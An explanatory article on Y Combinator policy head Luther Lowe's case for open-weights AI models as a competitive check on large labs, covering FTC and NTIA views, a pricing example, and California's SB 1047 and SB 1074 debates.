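# Luther Lowe's case for open-weights AI as a check on incumbents

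## Who is Luther Lowe, and what is an open-weights model?

Luther Lowe is head of public policy at Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley company that funds and coaches startups in their first months. He argues that startups need AI models they can download and run themselves, because otherwise a few large companies will control the technology that everyone else builds on. He also warns that careless AI rules could suppress these models and so protect the companies already ahead.

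Lowe's argument predates the current AI industry. He spent more than a decade accusing Google of using its search engine to hold back a smaller company, and his case about AI is largely the same complaint about a different bottleneck.

### From Yelp to Y Combinator

In 2008 Lowe joined the young company Yelp, whose website collects customers' reviews of restaurants and other local businesses. Yelp depended on Google because many people looking for a restaurant start at a search engine. According to Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator’s Luther Lowe*, Google at one point tried to buy Yelp. Yelp complained that Google then favoured its own restaurant reviews in its search results.

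This is usually called self-preferencing, where a company that runs a search engine, app store or marketplace gives its own products the best places in it. Google's reviews did not have to be better than Yelp's for the tactic to work. A review site that loses visitors also loses people who write reviews, so its product gets worse over time. Lowe counts that decline as a harm to consumers. In Recall's *Why Y Combinator is Working to Make a Name for Itself* (2024), an automated summary of an interview he gave that June, he treats worse products from rivals as effectively a price increase.

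Lowe's job was to make sure lawmakers in Washington and Europe heard Yelp's side. A directory biography, VCDir's *Luther Lowe*, emphasizes his effort to persuade the European Commission that Google was violating EU competition law, and quotes Politico calling him "Google's chief antagonist in the U.S." The dispute continued after he left Yelp, which sued Google over local search in August 2024.

By then Lowe had moved to YC, which hired him in October 2023. He told Axios (*Y Combinator hires Yelp veteran to lead public policy*) that his work would probably cover three areas: access to talent (immigration, and the noncompete clauses that stop employees joining a rival), access to markets (antitrust above all) and AI. At the time, more than half of the companies in YC's latest intake described themselves as working on AI or something close to it. Lowe also explained YC's business at a public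 event reported by TechCrunch. A startup gives YC roughly a tenth of its shares, by his rounded figure, in return for half a million dollars and about twelve weeks of intensive mentoring. YC had done this with around 5,000 companies. Its shares in them matter to an objection discussed below.

### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer has the model make predictions about enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve those predictions. The weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

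The owner of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. Anthropic sells closed models, and OpenAI and Google offer mostly closed ones, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A customer's software sends requests to the owner's computers and receives answers through a paid connection called an API (application programming interface). Casetext, a legal-software startup that YC had funded, built its CoCounsel assistant this way in 2023, using OpenAI's GPT-4. A startup using an API avoids the cost of training a model or buying machines to run one. But the owner sets the price and terms, and sometimes even the owner can't control whether the model stays available. In 2026, US export controls took one frontier developer's models offline for almost three weeks, disrupting the organisations that used them, according to Engine's *Predicable, consistent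 policy and open source key to startup competitiveness*.

The developer of an open-weights model publishes its numerical weights. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) posted defines such models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. Startups can build their own products on these models. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), the coding-software company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 to more than a million daily users, and within hours a developer found that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Tunguz reports that Composer 2 performed almost as well as the best models at an eighth of the price.

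Adapting a model in this way usually involves fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts the existing weights for a particular task, such as editing code. A startup that fine-tunes an open-weights model keeps the adjusted weights. Owners of closed models sometimes sell fine-tuning too, but they keep the adjusted weights on their own machines.

A model with free weights still costs money to run. Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (here meaning weights), and its most capable version needs a cluster of Nvidia chips costing several million dollars, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026). Few young companies will buy such a cluster. They can instead pay a hosting company to run the model, and Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*, name Baseten and Fireworks as two startups that offer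 this service. So a startup using an open-weights model may well be renting, just like one using a closed model, but it can move the same model to another host if the first raises its prices.

"Open source" is the less precise term. In ordinary software, it means that programmers publish their code under a licence that lets others use and change it. A full equivalent for AI would include the training code and training data as well as the weights, but many developers of "open-source" models release only the weights. People in the 2024 debate rarely addressed this difference. In the post *Why YC went to DC*, YC's chief executive Garry Tan defines open-source models by their publicly accessible "underlying code" (Tan, 2024), although a startup that cannot afford to train a model would have little use for code without weights. Lowe also says "open source", which can usually be read as "open weights"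 in both his remarks and Tan's.

### "Tech is not a monolith"

That phrase, which Lowe used with Bloomberg, is the starting point of his politics. Lawmakers had long heard about technology from the largest companies, which in his view misrepresented everyone smaller. He and Tan call the smaller companies "little tech". Tan popularised the term, but he recalls first hearing it at a White House meeting with the competition scholar Tim Wu, which Lowe took him to. He told the story in a conversation with Lowe that YC filmed in Washington in spring 2024 (Ochtarcus' *Standing Up For Startups* is a transcript). The term identifies these companies as a political interest, though nobody at YC wants them to stay little.

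Gary Shapiro, who runs the Consumer Technology Association, the industry's largest trade body, thinks little tech hardly has a separate interest from big tech. The two "agree on everything" outside some very narrow areas, he said in remarks quoted in Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington*. Lowe partly agrees, saying in the YC video that startups and Microsoft, for instance, want much the same thing on skilled immigration. But the areas Shapiro calls narrow include the one Lowe cares about most, where a large company controls something that a small one has to go through to reach its customers. It is hard to see how they could agree there, because the large company's revenue is the small one's cost.

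Lowe calls such a place a "choke point". He objects to a company using its dominance of one market to take over a neighboring one, but not to the dominance itself. If you have a monopoly in search or smartphones, he says in the video, "good for you". At the TechCrunch event he cited Apple, which has so often built small developers' ideas into its own software that the practice has a name, "sherlocking". He wants the law to stop the largest firms from favoring their own products and to require interoperability, so that their products have to work with other companies' products.

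In the interview that Recall summarises, Lowe says that AI policy should be closely tied to competition policy. His history makes this view understandable. A startup that rents its model through an API depends on the model's owner roughly as Yelp depended on Google, and the owner may decide to sell a rival product.

### The rules Lowe supports

Lowe defends the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the European Union's competition law for large online platforms, so he should not be classed as an advocate of deregulation. The DMA is one of the most interventionist technology laws, and many American technology companies detest it. It places duties on "gatekeepers", which CSIS's *Guarding the Gates* describes as firms with at least €7.5 billion in annual European turnover, 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Lowe told the TechCrunch audience that the law was "not perfect,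 but at least they're taking a stab" at the worst self-preferencing, and he defended it again in a *Financial Times* article in 2025.

YC then tried to bring something similar to California. In March 2026 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1074, the BASED Act, with YC as one of two co-sponsors (in California, outside groups that help promote a bill). The other, Economic Security California Action, set out the terms in *New Bill Would Ban Self-Preferencing by Trillion Dollar Big Tech Companies* (2026). The bill covered platforms that serve at least 100 million Americans a month and whose owners have a market value of $1 trillion or more. It would have barred them from rigging search results in favour of their own products, using sellers' private data to build competing ones, making access to the platform conditional on buying other services, and preventing customers from moving their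 data elsewhere. Injured businesses and consumers could have sued, and so could the state's attorney general.

Wiener also wrote SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Lowe had organised startups to oppose in 2024. In *The BASED Act Comes for Big Tech*, Tan insists that opposing SB 1047 and supporting SB 1074 are consistent because both protect startups, first from overzealous regulation and now from trillion-dollar incumbents rigging the market. This explanation is coherent and fits what Lowe has said elsewhere, but it is Tan's. Lowe's own arguments are hard to find in the public case for SB 1074. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, collects endorsements from Tan, Yelp's chief executive Jeremy Stoppelman and more than a dozen others, but not from Lowe. YC's co-sponsorship is good evidence that its head of policy supported the bill, but it doesn't show how he would have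 argued for it.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Letter of Caution Regarding SB 1074* (2026) accuses the bill's drafters of confusing harm to particular competitors with harm to consumers and to competition itself. This is a serious criticism of any law against self-preferencing, since a search engine that shows its own map or reviews may be saving people a click. Lowe offers the right kind of answer, which is that the disadvantaged rival's product gets worse and consumers lose by it. Whether this happens with a given product is a question of fact, and a flat ban would apply regardless of the answer.

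The bill passed the Senate Judiciary Committee by 8 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to Economic Security California Action's *Statement From Teri Olle on the Importance of Protecting Competition* (2026). The following Monday it stalled on a 3–3 tie in the Senate's privacy committee. Axios' *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls* (2026) reports that Wiener said he would revive it. Tan lists the companies it covered as Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Even as law, the bill would have addressed the platforms startups use to reach customers but not the labs that supply their models. YC's remedy for the labs is open weights.

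### Whose interest does YC represent?

YC owns shares in the startups it speaks for, and startup investors often make money when a larger company, frequently Google, Meta or Amazon, buys one. David Karpf, a professor of media and public affairs at George Washington University, told Gazetteer SF that the little-tech campaign "is not really about competition." On his reading, investors use the language of antitrust to protect their right to sell startups to large tech companies.

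Lowe acknowledged the awkwardness when he took the job, telling Axios that many venture capitalists "don't want to bite the hand that feeds them". But he denied that his old work conflicted with his new employer's interests, because even a founder who hopes to sell is better off with "five companies wanting to buy you". A year later he made the same point to Bloomberg, contrasting "four or five willing acquirers" with a single offer made at gunpoint. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, preferred a dozen possible buyers to one or two, according to Revolution's *Powering Little Tech and Protecting Consumers in the Age of AI* (2024). The FTC also came out in support of open-weights models that summer.

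The reply explains why an investor might want a weaker Google while still hoping to sell to it. It does not fully answer Karpf's complaint. Having several bidders raises a startup's price, but one of them still absorbs it. If the same few giants bid each time, the founders get richer without the market becoming any less concentrated.

YC's interest in open models is more straightforward. Its companies buy AI, so cheaper AI helps them whether or not they are later acquired. Weber and Renbarger similarly describe the industry's 2026 quarrel over Chinese open-weights models as one between companies that sell models and their customers. YC also has ties to OpenAI, which sells models and employs many former YC staff. According to Recall's summary, Lowe calls that relationship generally good and asks that founders be free to build on OpenAI's models or on open ones. YC still stands to gain from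 lower AI prices, but this interest is closer to the public's than an investor's interest in a lucrative sale is.

### What Lowe has said about open models

Lowe has said very little about open-weights models, at least in words that are certainly his. The record of his views consists of posts on X, statements to the press, a few interviews, and a memo against SB 1047 known through Bloomberg's account of it. Most of this concerns Google, self-preferencing or the need for startups to have a presence in Washington. A typical example is his comment to Axios (2025) when YC and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a lobbying group for AI startups: "Six or so huge companies can't be the ones dictating policies".

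His most direct remark on open models is an unfinished sentence in the spring 2024 video. He says he wants to ensure that "open source foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that others build on, "are safe from just getting", before someone, apparently Tan, interrupts with "Regulated. Criminalized." According to Recall's summary of the June 2024 interview, Lowe went further and called open-source AI crucial, so that smaller companies can build on such models without worrying about safety regulation or control by a few large firms. Because the summary is a paraphrase, it is weaker evidence of his views than a direct quotation.

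Tan made the fuller case, writing in June 2024 that closed models "can limit competition and concentrate power" and that safety concerns about open ones had so far proved overblown. Lowe may well have contributed to such texts. He is the only person listed under "Policy" on Y Combinator's staff page, *People*, and Bloomberg reports that he urged Tan to write to California's governor against SB 1047. In August 2026 he returned to the subject in public, but as the interviewer of Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Y Combinator (2026) posted their conversation, which covers why the administration supports open-source AI and how to regulate without creating "incumbent moats". Most of the views in Summify's *Michael Kratsios*, an automated summary of the conversation, are Kratsios's.

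## How are open-weights models supposed to help startups, and what did the FTC say?

The argument starts from the cost of training a model. OpenAI spent about $100 million to train GPT-4, according to *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. NTIA estimated that Meta would spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024. A startup with half a million dollars from Y Combinator can't train anything comparable, so it builds on a model someone else trained.

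If a startup builds on a closed model, the model's owner controls the price and terms and, as NTIA notes, can cut off API access if the startup threatens to compete with it. A startup with its own copy of a model's weights avoids much of this control. It can also keep using a version it likes after the developer has moved on to a newer one, and it can keep confidential data away from the developer, which NTIA thinks may matter especially in health care and education.

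The last step in the argument is that open models also help startups that never use them. If a closed model's customers could leave easily, its owner would have a reason to hold the price down for everyone, including those who stay. Lowe and Tan need this step because without it, open weights would be a useful free input but hardly a check on the largest labs. In public, they mostly state the conclusion, that open models keep a few companies from controlling AI. Their ally Lina Khan, the FTC chair, makes the fuller economic case.

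### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a startup pays $40,000 a month for a closed model, and the model's owner raises the price to $60,000. If the startup has no alternative, it must pay an extra $240,000 a year or drop the product.

Now suppose an open-weights model does the job equally well. It costs $30,000 a month to run, and switching to it costs a one-time $60,000 for engineers to rewrite and retest the startup's software. The startup saves $30,000 a month, so it recovers the switching cost in two months. Over the first year it spends $420,000 instead of the $720,000 it would spend without switching.

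These numbers are a little unrealistic, because switching would have paid for itself in six months even at the old price, and a sensible founder would probably have done it already. A startup that stayed presumably thought the closed model was better. Suppose the open model makes more mistakes, which cost the startup $10,000 a month in lost customers and staff time. The open model's full cost is then $40,000 a month, the same as the closed model's old price, so the startup has no reason to switch until the price rises. After the rise, it would recover the $60,000 cost of switching in three months.

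The closed model's owner can do the same sum. If the startup plans a year ahead, the highest price it will put up with is

highest price = R + Q + S/12

where R is the monthly cost of running the open model, Q is the monthly cost of that model's faults, and S is the one-time cost of switching. Here that comes to $30,000 + $10,000 + $5,000, or $45,000. The owner can get away with raising the price by an eighth, but not by half.

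If the open model is clearly worse, this protection disappears:

| Monthly cost of the open model's faults (Q) | Full monthly cost of the open model | Time to recover the $60,000 after the price rise | Highest closed price worth paying over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30,000 | 2 months | $35,000 |
| $10,000 | $40,000 | 3 months | $45,000 |
| $25,000 | $55,000 | 12 months | $60,000 |
| $35,000 | $65,000 | never | $70,000 |

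In the last row the startup pays the full increase, and the owner could charge another $10,000 before losing the customer. So the argument depends heavily on the gap in quality, which varies by task. An open model that sorts customer emails as well as any closed one may be very bad at a long programming job.

The example leaves out two complications. An owner that charges all its customers the same price won't lower it for one startup, so the threat to leave works only if many customers could leave. A second closed model could also restrain the price just as well, if a rival lab offered one of equal quality for $40,000 and moving to it also cost $60,000. Open weights therefore add less where closed labs already compete hard. They still help because many hosting companies can sell the same open model, which pushes its price towards the cost of running it, and because no single owner can withdraw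 it from all of them.

### Khan's speech at Y Combinator

Khan spoke at YC's San Francisco headquarters on 25 July 2024, at Tan's invitation. She told the founders that the usual definition of open source "does not translate neatly to AI", so the FTC says "open-weights models" instead of "open-source models" (official text in Khan, 2024, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*).

Khan's main precedent was Linux, the free operating system that programmers around the world have developed for more than thirty years. It now runs the New York Stock Exchange and the particle accelerators at CERN, and Khan said that some of YC's most successful companies might never have existed without open-source software. She thought open-weights models could help startups in a similar way, by letting them spend their capital on products instead of training. The models could also free startups from the "arbitrary whims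 of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers", such as a model owner's sudden decision to charge much more for API access.

The comparison with Linux supports the claim about costs better than the claim about independence. If a company stops contributing to Linux, other programmers can carry on, since the work mostly takes skill and time. A community that has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune them, but it can't train the next generation without money and computing power. NTIA adds that developers of open models generally don't see how people use them, so they lack the feedback that closed developers use to improve their products.

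Khan gave three cautions, the first about who owns the open model. She said some firms follow an "open-first, closed-later" strategy of using openness to attract developers and grow quickly, then closing the system once people depend on it. Her example was Facebook. In a lawsuit against Meta, the FTC alleges that the company let outside developers build apps that worked with Facebook, then restricted access for those that challenged it.

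The parallel is imperfect because those apps needed a continuing connection to Facebook, which Meta could cut, whereas a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. But the developer can keep its next model closed, and a startup that has built everything on the old one will fall behind its competitors within a year or so. In the worked example, this corresponds to Q growing every month. Khan's warning still applies, though the harm would come more slowly than it did for Facebook's app developers.

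She then said that a developer can publish a model's weights under a licence that stops others from using them "to meaningfully compete in the marketplace". A startup might be allowed to download and run such a model, but not to sell a product that competes with the developer's own. That model would be nearly useless for Lowe's purposes, since he wants startups to be able to challenge the companies they depend on. A founder has to read the licence to check for such terms, because a model can count as open-weights with or without them.

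Her remaining caution was that criminals use AI to clone voices for fraud and to make sexual images of others, including children, without their consent. "This isn't speculation," Khan said. Open weights make such misuse harder to stop, because the developer can't watch what people do with their own copies or shut those copies down. Understanding AI's report from the event, *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, explains that fine-tuning can also easily remove a model's safeguards. The competition argument leaves out these harms. In the worked example, the startup gets all the savings, while the victims of a cloned voice have no part in the transaction.

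The prepared text takes no position on SB 1047, whose author, Scott Wiener, spoke at the same event. When asked about the bill, Khan declined to comment on it directly, according to GovTech's *Will California's Proposed AI Models Act Stifle Innovation?*, a reprint of the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s report. She said in general that protecting openness in AI was important, partly because building a model from scratch costs billions of dollars. Opponents of the bill could fairly cite her on the value of open weights, but not as a critic of the bill.

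### The staff post, and what Lowe did with the FTC's support

Two weeks before the speech, on 10 July, staff in the FTC's Office of Technology published a blog post, *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*. Jung (2024) quotes its main points in *Comments of Andy Jung, TechFreedom, At the FTC Open Commission Meeting*. The staff expected open-weights models to encourage innovation and competition, give consumers more choice and reduce costs. Some of these models run on a person's device, which can improve privacy and security. But the same low costs help people who want to produce "spam, scams, and other harmful uses". Neither a staff post nor a chair's speech binds the agency, so the FTC's support was encouragement and created no new rule.

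Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, cited the post to argue against California's bill, SB 1047. He told the FTC's commissioners on 1 August that their existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices were a better way to deal with harmful AI than the bill. This was his own inference, since the passages he quotes don't mention the bill.

Lowe is not known to have quoted the FTC on open weights in any post or interview, though his memo against SB 1047 is not public in full. It would have been natural for him to do so. Khan ended her speech by attacking the belief that the technology sector is "a monolith", which is Lowe's own theme in nearly his own words, and he posted audio and a transcript of the event on X that day.

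Lowe could not have discussed either FTC statement in his podcast interview, because it came before both. TechCrunch's *Y Combinator sets its sights on D.C. with Luther Lowe* (2024) dates the episode to 26 June and places the conversation earlier that month. According to an automated summary, Recall's *Y Combinator sets its sights on D.C. with Luther Lowe* (2024), he supported the FTC's ban on noncompete clauses in the interview but thought the issue needed federal legislation. The evidence shows that Lowe and Khan held similar views and that he publicized hers, but it doesn't show that he based his case for open models on the FTC's authority.

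In 2025, under Khan's successor Andrew Ferguson, the FTC removed the staff post from its website. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, following a report in *Wired*, counts at least three AI posts by Khan's staff that disappeared within a few months. The removal is weak evidence of a new policy on open weights, because the Trump White House also favoured open models. It looks more like part of a broader removal of Khan's work.

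Later FTC comments on the subject are scarce. MLex's undated report *Antitrust enforcers ought to examine open-source AI ecosystem ‘more carefully’* cites an FTC official who says that open-source AI has both benefits and disadvantages for companies entering the market. Ferguson has spoken on the other half of Lowe's argument, that regulation can protect incumbents. In September 2026, a week after Anthropic's chief executive asked for permission to coordinate a slower pace of AI development with rivals, Ferguson criticized AI companies that seek both regulation and an exemption from antitrust law. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports him saying that they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. His criticism is consistent with Lowe's view of regulation,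 but it doesn't address whether published weights do what Khan hoped.

### Which market becomes more competitive?

The NTIA announced its report (NTIA 2024) on 30 July, five days after Khan's speech. The report recommended openness and active monitoring of the risks from powerful models. The NTIA was more guarded than Khan about competition, but it quoted the FTC staff post approvingly, so the two agencies' agreement on the benefits is not entirely independent.

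NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to do much to change the market for developing the most advanced models, because competitors also need computing power, engineers and data. For example, Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, when leading universities had hundreds.

NTIA expected open weights to lower the barriers to entry for companies that build products on models, and thought competition among them might increase even if there were only a few models to build on. For example, a hundred startups could sell rival legal assistants based on the same open model, while still only four or five companies could train a better one. NTIA warned that this could make AI look more competitive than it is, since a few firms would control the computing power and talent.

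Most of YC's startups build on models, so NTIA supports the part of the argument that matters most to YC commercially. It gives much less support to Lowe's larger claim, as paraphrased by Recall, that open-source AI prevents a handful of companies from controlling the technology. The worked example suggests a possible middle position, that an open model can limit what the leading labs charge without adding another leading lab. Even this depends on the comparison in the table. The research organisation RAND similarly told NTIA that the effect on competition would depend on the price and performance of open models relative to closed ones, and on whether small companies could adapt and run them as economically as large ones.

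Large companies also control the supply of open models, and they have their own reasons for publishing them. Two days before Khan spoke, Meta had released Llama 3.1, the most powerful open-weights model yet. According to Understanding AI, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had saved billions of dollars by releasing earlier designs, because its suppliers then standardized on them. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue in the *Wisconsin Law Review* that openness helps startups enter the market, but that technology giants can also use it to entrench their power. They object to calling AI simply "open" or "closed", because different parties control its many components, from computing power to labour. A company can give away one component and make its money from another.

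A startup that leaves OpenAI or Anthropic for an open model may well run it on a cloud whose owner holds equity in the lab it left. When Microsoft agreed in 2023 to offer one of Meta's earlier open models, a reporter asked why it would support something that might reduce the value of its investment in OpenAI. A spokesperson, quoted by NTIA, replied that giving developers a choice of models would help make Microsoft "the go-to cloud platform for AI work". In January 2025, FTC staff reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had together invested more than $20 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic in return for significant equity and some revenue-sharing rights.

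## Would SB 1047 have hurt open models and protected the largest labs?

In 2024, startups that wanted a powerful open model depended on a few large companies, especially Meta. A law that made Meta stop publishing weights could hurt startups even if it didn't apply to them. Critics feared that SB 1047, Scott Wiener's California bill, would have this effect. The bill required developers of very large models to test them for catastrophic risks, to write and follow a safety plan, and to answer to the state's attorney general if they were careless.

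### Lowe's campaign

YC came out against the bill on 21 June 2024, in a letter to two Assembly committee chairs signed by more than 140 founders of AI startups. Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* quotes Lowe's statement that this "grassroots letter" had "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours" and represented "the voice of 'Little Tech' in California". Lowe had some part in prompting the founders' opposition. According to Bloomberg, he went through the list of YC companies and asked those that the bill might affect to contact the Assembly's judiciary committee.

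The letter mentions open models, but Lowe's statement, as Politico quotes it, doesn't. YC and the founders wrote that open-source AI "plays a critical role in democratising access to cutting-edge technology", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). They also objected to the bill's shutdown duty, which they called a "kill switch" and thought could act as a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

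Lowe then invited every AI founder living in Wiener's San Francisco district to the late-July event at YC's headquarters where Khan spoke. More than 100 came. Wiener also attended and told them he supported open source. He reminded them that many people in technology had predicted an exodus from California over its 2018 privacy law, and said he was open to abolishing the new state office that would oversee the bill, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Afterwards Lowe wrote a memo about the discussion and had it distributed widely in Sacramento. Bloomberg quotes Lowe describing the founders as mostly Wiener's constituents, running startups "directly impacted by the proposed legislation".

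The Assembly passed the bill in August anyway, though 31 of its 80 members voted no or abstained. At Lowe's urging, Tan wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 26 September asking him to veto the bill, and Newsom did so three days later. "I like to think we had a big impact on that," Lowe told Bloomberg. Bloomberg noted that Newsom's explanation included many of the concerns from the July event, such as the bill's inflexibility.

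Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 only partly overlap with YC's objections. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mentions neither open models nor startups. He objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be "equally or even more dangerous", and that it ignored whether a company was using a model in a high-risk setting. YC had also criticized the size threshold, but a law written to meet Newsom's first objection would reach more small companies than SB 1047 would have.

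### What the bill required

The bill changed a good deal over the summer, and some of the criticism continued after the provisions it targeted were gone. The table compares the version that YC attacked, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), with the one that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). An "operation" is a single step of arithmetic during training, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.

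| | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | The same |
| Fine-tuned version that counts as a new covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million |
| Shutdown duty | The covered model, plus modified copies the developer controls | Only copies the developer controls |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
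| Yearly compliance document | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury penalty |
| Maximum fine | 10% of development cost, 30% for later violations | 10% and 30% of computing cost, only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Price of access to the model | Uniform and public | No rule |

SB 1047 covered extreme risks, which it called "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

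YC had a point about the shutdown duty in June. The text then required developers to be able to shut down "a covered model" without specifying whose copy. Nobody can switch off weights on a stranger's computer, so on a literal reading no developer could have published a covered model lawfully. Wiener replied on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), that he had never intended this and that an amendment had made the limit "crystal clear". A month later, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) pointed out in a letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that the text still limited the duty only for modified copies. The final version added the missing words, so the "de facto ban" argument then had to rest on other provisions.

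### Would startups have borne the duties themselves?

SB 1047 would have covered almost no open models. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model, 405B, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, according to Understanding AI. That was 38% of the bill's threshold for a covered model, so even the most powerful open model of the day fell below it. Andreessen Horowitz listed 405B among three models that already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, but that lower threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and Meta had trained Llama from scratch.

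A startup that spent $200,000 fine-tuning this model would have had no obligations under either version of the bill. In mid-2024, 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, so $200,000 bought about 2 × 10^23. Even if Meta had published a larger successor that did count as a covered model, the startup would have become responsible for its version only if it had used 150 times as much computing power and, under the final text, also spent 50 times as much money.

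At those prices, reaching the June threshold for fine-tuning already cost about $30 million, so the $10 million floor that legislators added in August changed nothing at first. But because computing keeps getting cheaper, a threshold based only on the number of operations would eventually have covered small companies, which the floor would have prevented.

Andreessen Horowitz also claimed, wrongly, that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill's duties fell on developers, which both versions defined as those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. The firm's claim that some startups raise well over $100 million, partly to train models, was better supported. Those startups have far more money than a young company with half a million dollars from YC. A few of them might have trained a covered model, though the threshold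 applied to the computing cost of one model, not to a company's whole budget.

Not all startups took YC's side. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, appears to list Imbue, Magic.dev and Notion among the bill's supporters. Lowe's phrase "directly impacted" would be accurate only for founders planning a $100 million training run or very expensive fine-tuning. The bill mattered to other founders through its effect on companies like Meta.

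### Could developers have gone to jail?

YC claimed in its letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The June text of the bill required developers to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying. Wiener called YC's claim a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not count.

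Andreessen Horowitz conceded that he was "generally correct" about this, but argued that the certificate would still do damage. A company officer would have to describe under oath the "nature and magnitude" of harms that nobody can measure well. Lawyers would advise listing every conceivable danger, which would make the certificate less useful. Large companies have plenty of lawyers for this, but startups would have to pay outside firms.

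Wiener was right about the law, and YC's sentence was false as written. The firm's reply makes a reasonable but different complaint, about paperwork, which concerns startups only if they train covered models. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, written by a doctor who supported an early version of the bill, points out that doctors routinely sign medical forms under penalty of perjury and don't go to jail when a diagnosis is wrong. Legislators removed the perjury penalty in August, so it was no longer at issue when the bill reached Newsom.

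In a complaint that bears on Lowe's job, Wiener also wrote in his letter that he had approached YC in 2023, before introducing the bill, and was still waiting in July 2024 for detailed suggestions on how to improve it.

### Would Meta have stopped publishing weights?

This is the more serious objection, and the amendments only partly addressed it. Llama was under the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2024 but probably wouldn't have stayed there. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, Meta would have reached the threshold in about eight months.

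Meta would then have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor modified versions of it caused a critical harm, and it could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. The final text made a company that spent more than $10 million and used more than 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning responsible for the result. Below that level, responsibility stayed with the original developer, according to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*. The definition of a modified copy is poorly drafted and, read literally, leaves out fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million, but Meta's safety plan would still have had to deal with later modifications. Meta also couldn't have used its licence to pass liability on to users, because the bill voided contract terms that did so in exchange for access.

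The committee's analysts doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of fine-tuned versions. They noted that, according to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words), while OpenAI said that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Under the bill, responsibility would have passed from the original developer to someone else only after vastly more fine-tuning than that.

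Supporters made the good point that the final bill required reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases, rather than a guarantee. Wiener and Mowshowitz both pointed out that a developer that failed to meet that standard and helped cause a disaster could expect to be sued under existing law. On this view, the bill mostly added published safety plans, audits and a clear role for the attorney general.

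The amendments did not reassure Brooks (2024), then head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image model Stable Diffusion. *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* overstates the bill by treating it as if it demanded guarantees. But Brooks's point that a jury would decide what was reasonable, and only at trial, still applies under the new standard. By then a disaster might have happened, and the jury would have to decide whether it had been reasonable to publish weights whose safeguards anyone could remove. The first fine for a model that cost $100 million in computing could be at most $10 million, which Meta could easily afford, but damages for a disaster could be far larger. Understanding AI reasonably predicted that corporate lawyers would advise against the risk of releasing the weights.

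Meta warned that developers would be less likely to release models openly if they feared being held responsible for every use, according to The Markup. Meta had an obvious interest in saying so, but its decision about whether to release models openly also mattered more than any other company's.

Both sides thought SB 1047 could eventually restrict the open release of the most capable models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) concedes that the bill would ban no existing open model, but predicts a gradual phasing out of open-source AI near the frontier. Astral Codex Ten accepts that companies could eventually have to stop publishing the most capable models, once these could really help build weapons or cause a $500 million cyberattack, and says this sounds good. The two sides disagreed about how soon models would become that dangerous,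 and whether cautious companies would hold back harmless ones in the meantime.

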